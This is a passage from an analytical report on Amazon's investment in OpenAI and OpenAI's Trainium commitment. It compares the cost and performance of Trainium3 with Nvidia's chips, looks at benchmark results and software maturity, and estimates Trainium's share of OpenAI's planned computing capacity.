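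Amazon also gave up whatever leverage the letter provided when it paid in full, because it can no longer withhold money if OpenAI goes bankrupt or breaks a commercial agreement. OpenAI's obligation to use Trainium now rests on the cloud contract, without a further $35 billion as an incentive.

### A contract twice the size of the investment

Amazon can point out that OpenAI has promised to spend $100 billion at AWS, twice what Amazon invested. Counting the earlier $38 billion contract, the investment equals about 36 percent of OpenAI's commitments. Even if OpenAI spent all of Amazon's investment at AWS, it would need to get most of the money elsewhere.

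Comparing Amazon's $50 billion investment directly with OpenAI's $100 billion commitment makes the investment look smaller than it is, because Amazon paid within about five months and OpenAI pays over eight years. Spread evenly, the $100 billion is $12.5 billion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, a plausible return for an investor to demand, eight such year-end payments are worth about $67 billion today. Amazon's $50 billion is about three quarters of that. The share would be higher if most of OpenAI's payments come late in the contract, which is likely because the Trainium capacity only starts arriving in 2027.

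The $100 billion is also revenue and not profit, so Amazon won't get its investment back twice over.

Whether the deal is circular also depends on where the rest of OpenAI's money comes from. If it comes from people and businesses that pay to use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, the deal is not circular, and Amazon's $50 billion has helped a growing company pay its bills earlier. If it comes from Nvidia and Microsoft, those suppliers are also financing their own customer.

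### What the shares are worth if OpenAI falters

The most Lucent could get from its loans was repayment with interest, while the value of Amazon's shares in OpenAI has no upper limit. For example, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025, and its quarterly report valued the resulting holdings at about $74 billion at the end of March 2026. Most of that is a gain on paper, but it is far more than a supplier could expect to make by lending to a customer.

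The OpenAI shares had not produced a similar gain by August. 张 put OpenAI's valuation then at about $852 billion and Amazon's stake at about 5 percent. The valuation was $730 billion in February before the new investment, so most or all of the increase is probably the money that investors put in. Amazon also can't count on selling quickly after a listing. 钛媒体 reported that it expects the usual lock-up, a period after a public offering when existing shareholders may not sell.

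The larger problem is that Amazon could lose on its shares and the contract at the same time. If OpenAI runs short of customers or cash, its shares will fall and it will probably use less computing than planned. If its value halved and it took only half of the services in the $100 billion contract, Amazon would lose $25 billion on the shares and $50 billion of expected revenue, with some of the chips already installed. A supplier that had not invested in OpenAI would avoid the loss on the shares.

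Preferred shares normally offer some protection because their holders get money back before ordinary shareholders if a company fails. But they rank behind creditors, and Amazon's will turn into ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public.

Amazon wrote in its quarterly report that the most it can lose on investments such as OpenAI is generally their recorded value plus any funding it still owes. That limit doesn't include whatever AWS spends on chips and data centers for OpenAI.

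### Finding another user for the chips

AWS owns the chips, so it could rent them to other customers if OpenAI left, and at the moment it would probably have little trouble doing so. AWS's sales grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its backlog, or contracted revenue for services not yet delivered, had reached $578 billion. Amazon also intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027 because of strong demand (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), which would give it another market for spare chips.

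But the demand that matters is the demand on the day OpenAI leaves, which depends on why it leaves:

| Why OpenAI uses less Trainium | Amazon's OpenAI shares | Demand for the spare chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals take its customers | Fall | Probably strong, because the rivals need more computing |
| Demand for AI drops everywhere | Fall | Weak |
| Trainium disappoints | May hold their value | Weak, because other customers would have similar problems |

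Amazon would fare best in the first case, since its Anthropic holdings might gain what its OpenAI shares lost. In an industry-wide slump, it would lose on the shares, the contract and the resale price of the capacity at once. Investors are already nervous about such a slump. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading in October, partly because of how much cash it is spending on AI.

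The most obvious replacement for OpenAI is Anthropic, which Amazon (2026) expects to take up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic would bring real demand from businesses that already pay for its models. But Amazon funds Anthropic too, so giving it OpenAI's chips wouldn't answer the objection that Amazon is financing its own customer.

### AMD, Nvidia and Amazon's deal with Anthropic

Several suppliers have invested in companies that buy from them. Microsoft, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it cloud services. The arrangements differ in how directly they reward the customer for buying.

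AMD's deal with OpenAI links financing to chip purchases more directly than OpenAI's other deals do. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants, giving it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. They work like a rebate paid in shares, which grows as OpenAI buys more chips. AMD doesn't have to put cash into OpenAI, and its existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

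Nvidia first planned a similar arrangement with cash. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in installments as OpenAI brought Nvidia's systems into service. But in February 2026 it contributed $30 billion, in the same funding round as Amazon.

Amazon has a more openly circular arrangement with Anthropic than with OpenAI. After the first quarter, it agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in exchange for convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) or, after a listing, ordinary shares. None of the money was available at the start. Amazon releases it as it delivers computing capacity under their cloud contract, so Anthropic can draw more of Amazon's money with each stage of its expansion at AWS.

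Amazon disclosed that connection in its quarterly report, but for the OpenAI investment it mentioned only unspecified milestones and a listing. Amazon's published terms for OpenAI therefore tie its money to chip use less closely than its terms for Anthropic or AMD's warrants do. But Amazon's $50 billion cash investment in OpenAI is larger than Nvidia's and larger than the most Amazon has promised Anthropic, and Amazon paid all of it before the first of OpenAI's 2 gigawatts was due.

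## Whether Trainium can do the work of Nvidia's chips

If Trainium does the same work as Nvidia's chips for less money, OpenAI had a good reason to choose it even without Amazon's $50 billion. The best public evidence is a November 2026 test by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers. In that test, a Trainium3 chip did about as much work as one of Nvidia's GB300 chips at less than half the cost. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, did better than both. The test used another company's model, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI has run any of its own models on Trainium.

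### Inside a Trainium3 chip

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each with four kinds of compute engine that can work at the same time. The tensor engine does most of the arithmetic by multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold a model's weights (the values it learned in training). The vector engine handles operations across many numbers, such as adding them up. The scalar engine applies a function, such as an exponential, to each number separately. Small programmable processors do whatever doesn't suit the other three.

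Each core also has 32 megabytes of fast memory next to its engines, and a smaller store where the tensor engine adds up partial results. The fast memory totals about 256 megabytes across the chip, far too little for a large model. The weights therefore sit in 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the chip, and the engines have to wait for data to arrive from there. Software controls what stays in Trainium's fast memory, a job that hardware does on most processors. This makes the timing predictable but gives programmers more to get right.

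*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) views this design favorably. Nvidia first built its GPUs for graphics and has added AI hardware with each generation, whereas Annapurna designed Trainium around tiles, the small blocks into which software divides a matrix. In the paper's measurements, Trainium3 reached the full speed of its HBM even when moving small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do.

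An accelerator can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers lose some accuracy, but they take up less memory and move faster, and most accelerators also calculate faster with them. Trainium3 is nearly four times as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit ones, but it is no faster with 4-bit numbers (FP4) than with 8-bit ones. The GB300 is about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

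A large model needs many chips, so the links between them matter too. Amazon joins up to 144 Trainium3 chips into one machine called an UltraServer. In the largest Trainium2 server, 64 chips formed a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connected only to its neighbors, according to SemiAnalysis. Trainium3 uses switches instead, so data no longer has to pass through a string of other chips. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) called the result an "Amazon Basics" version of an Nvidia rack.

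The switches help most with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to the right chips and back. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* describes short delays as critical both for this and for training large models. Amazon says that for the largest jobs it can connect thousands of UltraServers, with up to a million Trainium chips in total.

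### Specifications beside Nvidia's

A Trainium3 chip has about half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Amazon makes up the difference by putting twice as many chips in a server as Nvidia's GB300 system, which has 72. In the table, one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's multiplied by the improvements Amazon has announced.

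| Per chip | Trainium3 | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Trainium4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 speed, petaflops | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 | – |
| FP4 speed, petaflops | 2.5 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| HBM, gigabytes | 144 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| HBM speed, terabytes a second | 4.9 | 8 | 22 | 24.5 |

Whole servers compare differently:

| Per server | Trainium3 (144 chips) | GB300 (72 GPUs) | Vera Rubin (72 GPUs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
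| FP8 speed, petaflops | 360 | 360 | 1,260 |
| FP4 speed, petaflops | 360 | 1,080 | 3,600 |
| HBM, terabytes | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| HBM speed, terabytes a second | 706 | 576 | 1,584 |

A full Trainium3 server matches a GB300 server in FP8 speed and memory size, and its memory is 23 percent faster, but it has only a third of the GB300's FP4 speed. Vera Rubin is well ahead of both on everything except memory size. These speeds are theoretical peaks, and how much of them a model can use depends on the job.

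### When memory speed sets the limit

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for every token.

Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December, shows how much this matters. According to Xie and colleagues, Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, a chip has to read 55 gigabytes to produce one token:

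- Reading 55 gigabytes at 4.9 terabytes a second takes about 11 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic is about two calculations per weight, or 110 billion in total. At 2.5 petaflops it takes about 0.04 milliseconds.

The engines would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. One chip's memory could supply a single user with at most 89 tokens a second. Faster engines would make almost no difference, but faster memory or more chips would help. Ergo needs at least eight Trainium3 chips just to store its weights, and eight chips reading in parallel raise the limit to about 710 tokens a second, not counting time lost on the links between them.

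Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. This makes each token cheaper but slows the service for each user. Memory size also limits the number of users, because the system keeps a cache for every open conversation. For an agent working through a long task, that cache can take up many gigabytes.

For these reasons, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic.

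Training keeps the engines much busier than decode does because each step processes millions of tokens. Trainium3's fast memory therefore helps it less in training, where its limited arithmetic speed would slow it down. At the end of each step, thousands of chips also have to combine their corrections to the weights before they can continue, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

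### Trainium4 and Trainium3SR

Trainium4 should remove most of the memory gap with Vera Rubin. Haranas reported that Garman said in December it would have ten times Trainium3's FP4 speed, five times its memory speed and twice its memory capacity. A year earlier, Amazon had aimed for at least a sixfold gain in FP4 speed, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. On these figures, Trainium4 would have slightly faster memory than Vera Rubin and half its FP4 speed, so it should be competitive in decode and slower in prefill.

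Trainium4 will also arrive later than Vera Rubin, which AWS already rents out. In 2025 Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra, which follows Vera Rubin, for the second half of 2027, when the first Trainium4 servers are due.

Garman's claim that Trainium4 is twice as power-efficient seems inconsistent with his other figures. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and twice the work per watt would draw five times as much power at full speed. He may have measured efficiency on complete jobs, in which memory and links also use power. The doubling is still a better guide than the tenfold figure to how much work OpenAI's 2 gigawatts could support.

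Amazon's other new product, Trainium3SR, is for customers who want answers very quickly. It pairs Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a second chip that handles decode and keeps data in on-chip memory instead of HBM. Dotson reported that Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the second chip added. At one byte per weight, and without shortcuts such as guessing several tokens at once, generating 2,200 tokens a second for one user requires reading 121 terabytes of weights a second, the combined HBM bandwidth of about 25 Trainium3 chips.

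On-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM, so each chip can hold only a small part of a model, and the speed will probably be expensive. The speed could still suit a programmer waiting for a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. AWS offers Trainium3SR only in limited preview so far, and OpenAI made its commitment before Amazon announced this version.

### What SemiAnalysis measured

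SemiAnalysis tested Trainium3 with AgentX, a benchmark that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced in August. It replays real sessions with a coding agent and measures how quickly and cheaply different hardware can serve them. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, described the setup:

- The data came from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
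- The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output.
- The agent started helper agents in about 44 percent of sessions.
- The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in FP4.
- The software serving it was vLLM, a widely used open-source program.

This is fairly close to what OpenAI says it will do with the capacity. An agent sends a long and growing record of its work with each request and gets a short reply. More than 95 percent of the input in AgentX repeats what the system has already processed and can take from its cache.

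SemiAnalysis compared the chips on work per dollar. It estimated that a very large cloud company pays $1.05 an hour to own and run a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 an hour for a GB300. The last column below multiplies each result by the ratio of those costs to show how much work one chip did.

| Speed for each user, tokens a second | Trainium3's work per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's work per chip (GB300 = 1) |
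| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 at every speed, but almost entirely because it cost less. Per chip, the two performed about equally. At its best point, Trainium3 led by 4 percent, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

Matching the GB300 per chip is a good result for Trainium3, which has a sixth of the GB300's FP4 speed and about 60 percent of its memory speed. Software must have used a much larger share of Trainium3's capacity than of the GB300's. Faisal reported that SemiAnalysis credited the way Amazon spreads the model's experts across many chips. Trainium3's ability to read small pieces of data at full speed probably helped too. Engineers may also not have tuned this model as well for the GB300.

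Trainium3 took longer than Nvidia's GB300 to start answering. EconoTimes reported that at peak performance, nine out of ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Prefill has to finish before the first token appears, so Trainium3's weaker FP4 arithmetic is a likely cause. An agent that makes 50 requests this slow, one after another, could spend over two minutes longer waiting for first tokens on Trainium3. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the time to first token needs work, but found Trainium3 "very competitive" on the total time to complete a request.

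This result calls for caution because Amazon submitted it, and SemiAnalysis labeled it an "official preview" that might change as checking continued. Annapurna's engineers also helped SemiAnalysis understand the chip and validate its experiments. The costs are estimates of what Amazon spends, not of OpenAI's rent. If the chips do equal work, OpenAI saves money whenever a Trainium3 chip rents for less than a GB300, and Amazon could charge considerably less and still make a good profit.

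Nvidia may also improve its score. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained on a podcast that rivals were not submitting their chips to public tests. When Google entered its AI chip, the TPU, Nvidia responded with new results, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). Software tuning can change these comparisons within weeks, so I trust the direction of the Trainium3 result more than the exact ratios.

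### Nvidia's case for work per watt

Nvidia's answer to cheaper chips is that electricity is now scarcer than money. Converge Digest, a trade publication, sees work per megawatt becoming one of the main measures on which Nvidia competes. The argument is easiest to follow with made-up numbers for a site that can get only 10 megawatts:

| | Cost per hour | Value of the work per hour | Value per dollar of cost | Profit per hour |
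| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive, efficient chips | $11,000 | $30,000 | $2.73 | $19,000 |
| Cheap, less efficient chips | $5,000 | $22,000 | $4.40 | $17,000 |

The cheaper chips give much better value per dollar, but the owner earns less with them than with the expensive ones because it can't get power for more of the cheaper chips.

The logic is sound, and it is relevant to OpenAI because its commitment is measured in power. If Trainium does less work per watt than Nvidia's chips, OpenAI will get less computing from its 2 gigawatts than it would from 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's.

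Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much work per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on the GB300, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The test used AgentX sessions and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. In an earlier benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the GB300 could run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, an older Nvidia GPU, TechDefused reported.

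"Up to" matters a lot here because these tests count only work that reaches the user at a required speed. If the older machine can barely reach that speed, it can serve very few users, and the ratio becomes very large. Garman's figure of 2.5 times the GB300's inference performance is probably a better guide to ordinary use. By that figure, if a Vera Rubin server draws 50% more power than a GB300 server, it does about 1.7 times as much work per watt.

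The published AgentX ratios compare Trainium3 with the GB300 per dollar, so the comparison per watt has to be estimated. In a separate test of an earlier GLM model, SemiAnalysis recorded about 12,330 tokens a second per GB300 chip and 5.82 million per megawatt. That implies about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, which must include a share of the surrounding equipment. A Trainium3 chip did 90 to 104 percent as much work as a GB300 in AgentX, so it would match the GB300 per megawatt if it drew 1.9 to 2.2 kilowatts on the same basis. It could well draw less, because it has half the GB300's arithmetic speed and half its memory. Nvidia's argument is therefore weak for the GB300.

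The case for Nvidia is much stronger with Vera Rubin, which also beats Trainium3 on cost. Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 better per dollar than every accelerator except Vera Rubin. Faisal reported that Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard showed Vera Rubin doing 3.3 times as much work per dollar as Trainium3. Combined with the AgentX ratios, that would make Vera Rubin 6.5 to 7.5 times as good per dollar as the GB300. Vera Rubin has two and a half times the GB300's performance and a higher price, so its general advantage per dollar should be much smaller, and the 3.3 figure probably reflects favorable settings. But even a much smaller lead over Trainium3 would make any Trainium3 that OpenAI receives in 2027 worse value than Vera Rubin, unless Amazon lowers the price enough to compensate.

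### Training and the state of the software

Nvidia also argues that its software saves engineers' time. Programmers have been writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, since 2007. Most AI research code is written to run on it, and most of the bugs a new user might hit already have a fix.

Trainium's software started far behind Nvidia's but is improving quickly. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes a few weeks of training on Trainium3. Until recently, Trainium users had to use an add-on to PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI research. The add-on collected a program's operations and compiled them in a batch instead of running each one immediately, and it did not support PyTorch's usual methods for splitting a model across chips. Researchers had to add special commands throughout their code and relearn how to write a training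 program.

Amazon's new version runs PyTorch directly. In principle, a researcher changes "cuda" to "neuron" where the code names the hardware, and most of the rest works unchanged. Chen and Patel liked it and thought Amazon's profiler, the tool that shows where a program loses time, was "way better" than Nvidia's or AMD's. But they also hit a couple of bugs and judged the software far less mature than CUDA. Amazon tests the software automatically using up to 80,000 processor cores, which should help it catch such bugs earlier.

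A month later Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer the "humongous challenge" it had been. The two assessments are compatible, since the later article was mostly about inference. A company serving a model can spend weeks tuning a few important routines and then use them for months. Researchers constantly try new designs and need almost everything in PyTorch to work, including the parts Amazon hasn't tuned. CUDA's lead is therefore bigger in training than in inference.

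For a customer of OpenAI's size, the cost of the engineers is minor. Two hundred engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million, or 1.6 percent of the average of $12.5 billion a year that OpenAI has agreed to spend under the expansion. Delay would hurt more, because OpenAI released several new models in 2026, and if each one took an extra month to run well on Trainium, the Trainium capacity would serve older models much of the time.

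AI may be shrinking this advantage. Chen and Patel credited coding agents with part of Amazon's rapid progress, and OpenAI sells one of the best. OpenAI also has some experience with chips other than Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues list it among the customers for Google's TPUs, and it has designed its own accelerator, Jalapeño.

### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic's use of Trainium is the best evidence that a leading AI company can depend on the chips. Chen and Patel reported that Anthropic runs production inference on Trainium2 and Trainium3, which means paying customers already get answers from them. Faisal described Anthropic's use as "massive scale". A chip with serious reliability or accuracy problems would not last long in that role.

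The evidence on training is less clear. Amazon says Anthropic will use its Trainium capacity to train and run models, and SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to use the largest Trainium2 server for both. Amazon also lists Anthropic among six companies that cut their training costs by "up to 50%" compared with alternatives, but it doesn't name the alternatives or give a separate figure for each company.

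Chen and Patel wrote, more specifically, that Anthropic uses Trainium for reinforcement learning rollouts. Rollouts are a model's repeated attempts at a task, and producing them is inference. The training system then adjusts the model's weights to favor the attempts that worked. Rollouts can use a large part of the computing in modern training, but a company can run them on Trainium and adjust the weights on other chips. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it hasn't published which hardware it used for each part of each Claude model's training.

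Anthropic has been working with Trainium since at least November 2024, when it said its engineers were writing low-level kernels for the chips and contributing to Amazon's software. OpenAI will benefit from whatever Amazon fixed or built as a result, including more reliable servers and better tools, but it won't get Anthropic's own kernels.

OpenAI's models may also suit the chip less well. How well a model runs on particular hardware depends on the number and size of its experts, how it handles long conversations and which number format it uses. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format in 2025. If its main models also rely on 4-bit arithmetic, they gain more from Nvidia's chips than from Trainium3, at least in prefill. Trainium4's much faster 4-bit arithmetic would remove most of that problem.

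Anthropic's record makes it likely that OpenAI can serve its models on Trainium. It provides little evidence about what serving them will cost, and even less about whether OpenAI could train a new model on the chips.

### Whether OpenAI has used Trainium

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that OpenAI has run any of its own models on Trainium, for customers or in a published test. Altman and Garman told Stratechery about their plans in April, and Managed Agents has since reached public preview without either company saying which chips it uses.

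OpenAI's models are available on Bedrock, but that doesn't show whether Trainium can do the work of Nvidia's chips. Amazon says Bedrock already serves some production work on Trainium3. Bedrock also runs on Nvidia GPUs, though, and offers models from many companies, so the work on Trainium3 may not involve OpenAI's models.

Amazon has tested an OpenAI model, gpt-oss, on Trainium. When it launched Trainium3 in December 2025, it reported that gpt-oss had three times the throughput per chip and four times faster responses than on Trainium2. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, Amazon didn't need OpenAI's help. The test showed that Trainium3 can run a model with OpenAI's architecture and 4-bit format, but gpt-oss is far smaller than the models OpenAI sells, and Amazon didn't compare Trainium3 with Nvidia's chips.

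OpenAI may well be testing its larger models on Trainium privately. It has strong reason to, because it is about to rent 2 gigawatts of capacity and its contract with Amazon includes obligations on how the chips perform. Neither company has published any results.

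## How far the commitment reduces OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia

Measured by power, Trainium makes up about 6.5 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI has announced. Among the firmer commitments, its share is closer to 16 percent, and it is OpenAI's largest alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia still supplies most of that firmer capacity, and since signing with Amazon, OpenAI has leased a campus in Ohio whose first phase will use only Nvidia chips.

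### OpenAI's commitments by chip

On the day of the Trainium deal, OpenAI also announced a larger one with Nvidia. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI described 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity and 2 gigawatts for training, all on Vera Rubin systems. By August, Nvidia counted about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments from OpenAI through 2030, according to its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

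OpenAI had made other large chip deals in October 2025 with AMD and with Broadcom, which helps companies design and produce their own accelerators. In January 2026 it added Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer.

| Chips | Size | Announced | Timing | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, all deals | About 12 GW, possibly 16 | Total given August 2026 | Running now, growing through 2030 | A mix of installed systems, agreed capacity and a site lease |
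| Nvidia Vera Rubin (part of the 12) | 3 GW inference, 2 GW training | February 2026 | No schedule published | Agreed, but the contract is not public |
| OpenAI's own chip, with Broadcom | 10 GW | October 2025 | First systems due by end of 2026 | 1.3 GW planned for 2027; the rest is a forecast or a target |
| AMD | 6 GW | October 2025 | First gigawatt planned from late 2026 | Agreement signed; one provider named, for 0.457 GW |
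| Trainium | About 2 GW | February 2026 | Ramps up from 2027 | Contract signed; schedule and minimum payments not public |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | January 2026 | In stages through 2028 | Contract signed |
| Google's TPU | Not published | – | – | Unknown |

OpenAI's own chip is its largest planned alternative to Nvidia, but also the most uncertain. Broadcom began shipping the first generation, Jalapeño, in the summer of 2026. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that OpenAI planned to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts in 2028, according to *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026). These figures are a supplier's forecast, and OpenAI could still deploy the chips more slowly. Tan also doubted that customers would put the chips into service as fast as Broadcom could ship them. *Broadcom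 Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) lists memory shortages and late construction of data center buildings among the reasons.

Most of AMD's 6 gigawatts is also still to come. In November 2026 TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD's accelerators, became the first provider that OpenAI and AMD have named under their agreement. It will supply 457 megawatts, less than 8 percent of the AMD total, for six years. Deployment will start in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*).

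Shan and colleagues list OpenAI as a customer for Google's TPUs, but neither company has published an amount. The shares below exclude TPUs, which makes Trainium's share slightly too high.

### Trainium's share of the total

The announced totals add up to 30.75 gigawatts (12 + 10 + 6 + 2 + 0.75). Trainium's 2 gigawatts are 6.5 percent of that. If Nvidia's total grows from 12 to 16 gigawatts, Trainium's share falls to 5.8 percent.

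A stricter count requires some judgment about which capacity is firm. The count below includes the 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip planned for 2027, AMD's first gigawatt, and all of the Trainium and Cerebras contracts. It includes 7.75 gigawatts for Nvidia, after leaving out 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio campus, where OpenAI has leased a site but has announced no separate chip order.

OpenAI's known capacity and contracts roughly add up to that figure. OpenAI was running about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, probably almost all on Nvidia chips, and Vera Rubin adds 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's earlier AWS contract for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs could account for the remaining 0.85 gigawatts if it covers about 400,000 GPUs at 2.1 kilowatts each.

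Capacity due by the end of 2027 is harder to estimate because neither Amazon nor Nvidia has published a delivery schedule. The last row assumes that half of the Vera Rubin capacity, half a gigawatt of Cerebras capacity and a quarter of the Trainium commitment will be running by then.

| What counts | Total | Trainium | Trainium's share | Nvidia's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything announced | 30.75 GW | 2 GW | 6.5% | 39% |
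| Firmer commitments | 12.8 GW | 2 GW | 15.6% | 61% |
| Due by end of 2027 (estimate) | 8.55 GW | 0.5 GW | 6% | 61% |

The 2027 estimate depends on how quickly Amazon builds. Trainium's share would be about 3 percent with a quarter of a gigawatt running and 11 percent with a full gigawatt. The higher figure looks optimistic because Trainium4 servers only start to reach production in the second half of the year.

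The Trainium commitment lowers Nvidia's share of the firmer capacity from 72 percent to 61 percent. It lowers Nvidia's share of the announced totals only from 42 percent to 39 percent, because the AMD and Broadcom deals are so much larger. I would give the firmer count more weight for the next two years and less after that, since OpenAI's own chip could pass 5 gigawatts in 2028.

These shares measure power, not computing work. If Trainium did only 60 percent as much work per watt as OpenAI's other chips, its 15.6 percent of the firmer power would provide about 10 percent of the computing. The share will also shrink if OpenAI keeps adding capacity elsewhere, as its spending plans suggest it will. Its projected computing bill rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

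### How the same gigawatt gets counted twice

OpenAI announces chips, cloud contracts and sites separately, and one data center can appear in all three kinds of announcement. For example, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate. The 10 gigawatts refers to new energy infrastructure supporting the site. OpenAI (2026) put the computing capacity at about 8 gigawatts. Nvidia has so far guaranteed part of the costs for a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, which it already includes in its total of 12. Adding the 10-gigawatt campus to Nvidia's 12 gigawatts would count the first phase twice and treat the rest as chips OpenAI has ordered.

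Some cloud capacity is also counted in the chipmakers' totals. OpenAI's existing Nvidia systems run at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so its contracts with those companies overlap with Nvidia's total. TensorWave's 457 megawatts is likewise part of AMD's 6 gigawatts.

In April, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had contracted 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, 2 of them from Amazon. During the same 90 days, OpenAI had announced 5 gigawatts of Nvidia Vera Rubin capacity. If only 1 gigawatt of the new US capacity came from suppliers other than Amazon, most of those Nvidia chips must be going into data centers OpenAI had already arranged or sites it had yet to find.

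In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts, which its later total of 12 gigawatts most likely replaces. Adding the letter's 10 gigawatts, the Ohio campus and the 10 gigawatts of US capacity to the announced chip totals would give about 61 gigawatts and make Trainium appear to be only 3 percent of OpenAI's supply.

### What OpenAI operates now

OpenAI's most recent company-wide capacity figure, from January 2026, is about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, up from 200 megawatts in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). The 2-gigawatt Trainium commitment alone is therefore slightly larger than all the capacity OpenAI was running at the end of 2025.

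OpenAI will have more than 1.9 gigawatts by now, since AWS was due to finish installing its Nvidia GPUs during 2026. But OpenAI still has far less capacity running than it has planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* estimated that the most advanced of the seven US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's main data center program, was operating at 0.6 gigawatts, against more than 9 gigawatts planned across all seven. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also rejected an expansion in Texas, paused a project in Britain and abandoned a site in Norway.

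Some of OpenAI's work may already run on Trainium. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) described OpenAI as one of the chip's major users. It didn't say how much OpenAI used the chip or for which models, so it may have been referring to the commitment for 2027.

### A second chip vendor, through one cloud

All the large clouds offer Nvidia's chips, so OpenAI can move a model from Microsoft to Oracle with fairly little change to the software. This makes it less dependent on any one cloud provider, but it doesn't help if OpenAI has a dispute with Nvidia.

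Trainium gives OpenAI another chip supplier but makes it harder to change clouds. Until Amazon starts selling the chips outside AWS, which it plans to do in late 2027, software that OpenAI tunes for Trainium can run only on AWS. If AWS raised its prices or suffered a long outage, OpenAI could move the work back to GPUs elsewhere, but it would lose the benefit of that tuning and would need to find the GPUs.

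The commitment makes AWS a much larger supplier to OpenAI, which reduces OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft and Oracle. It does not add a new cloud provider, because OpenAI was already renting Nvidia GPUs from AWS.

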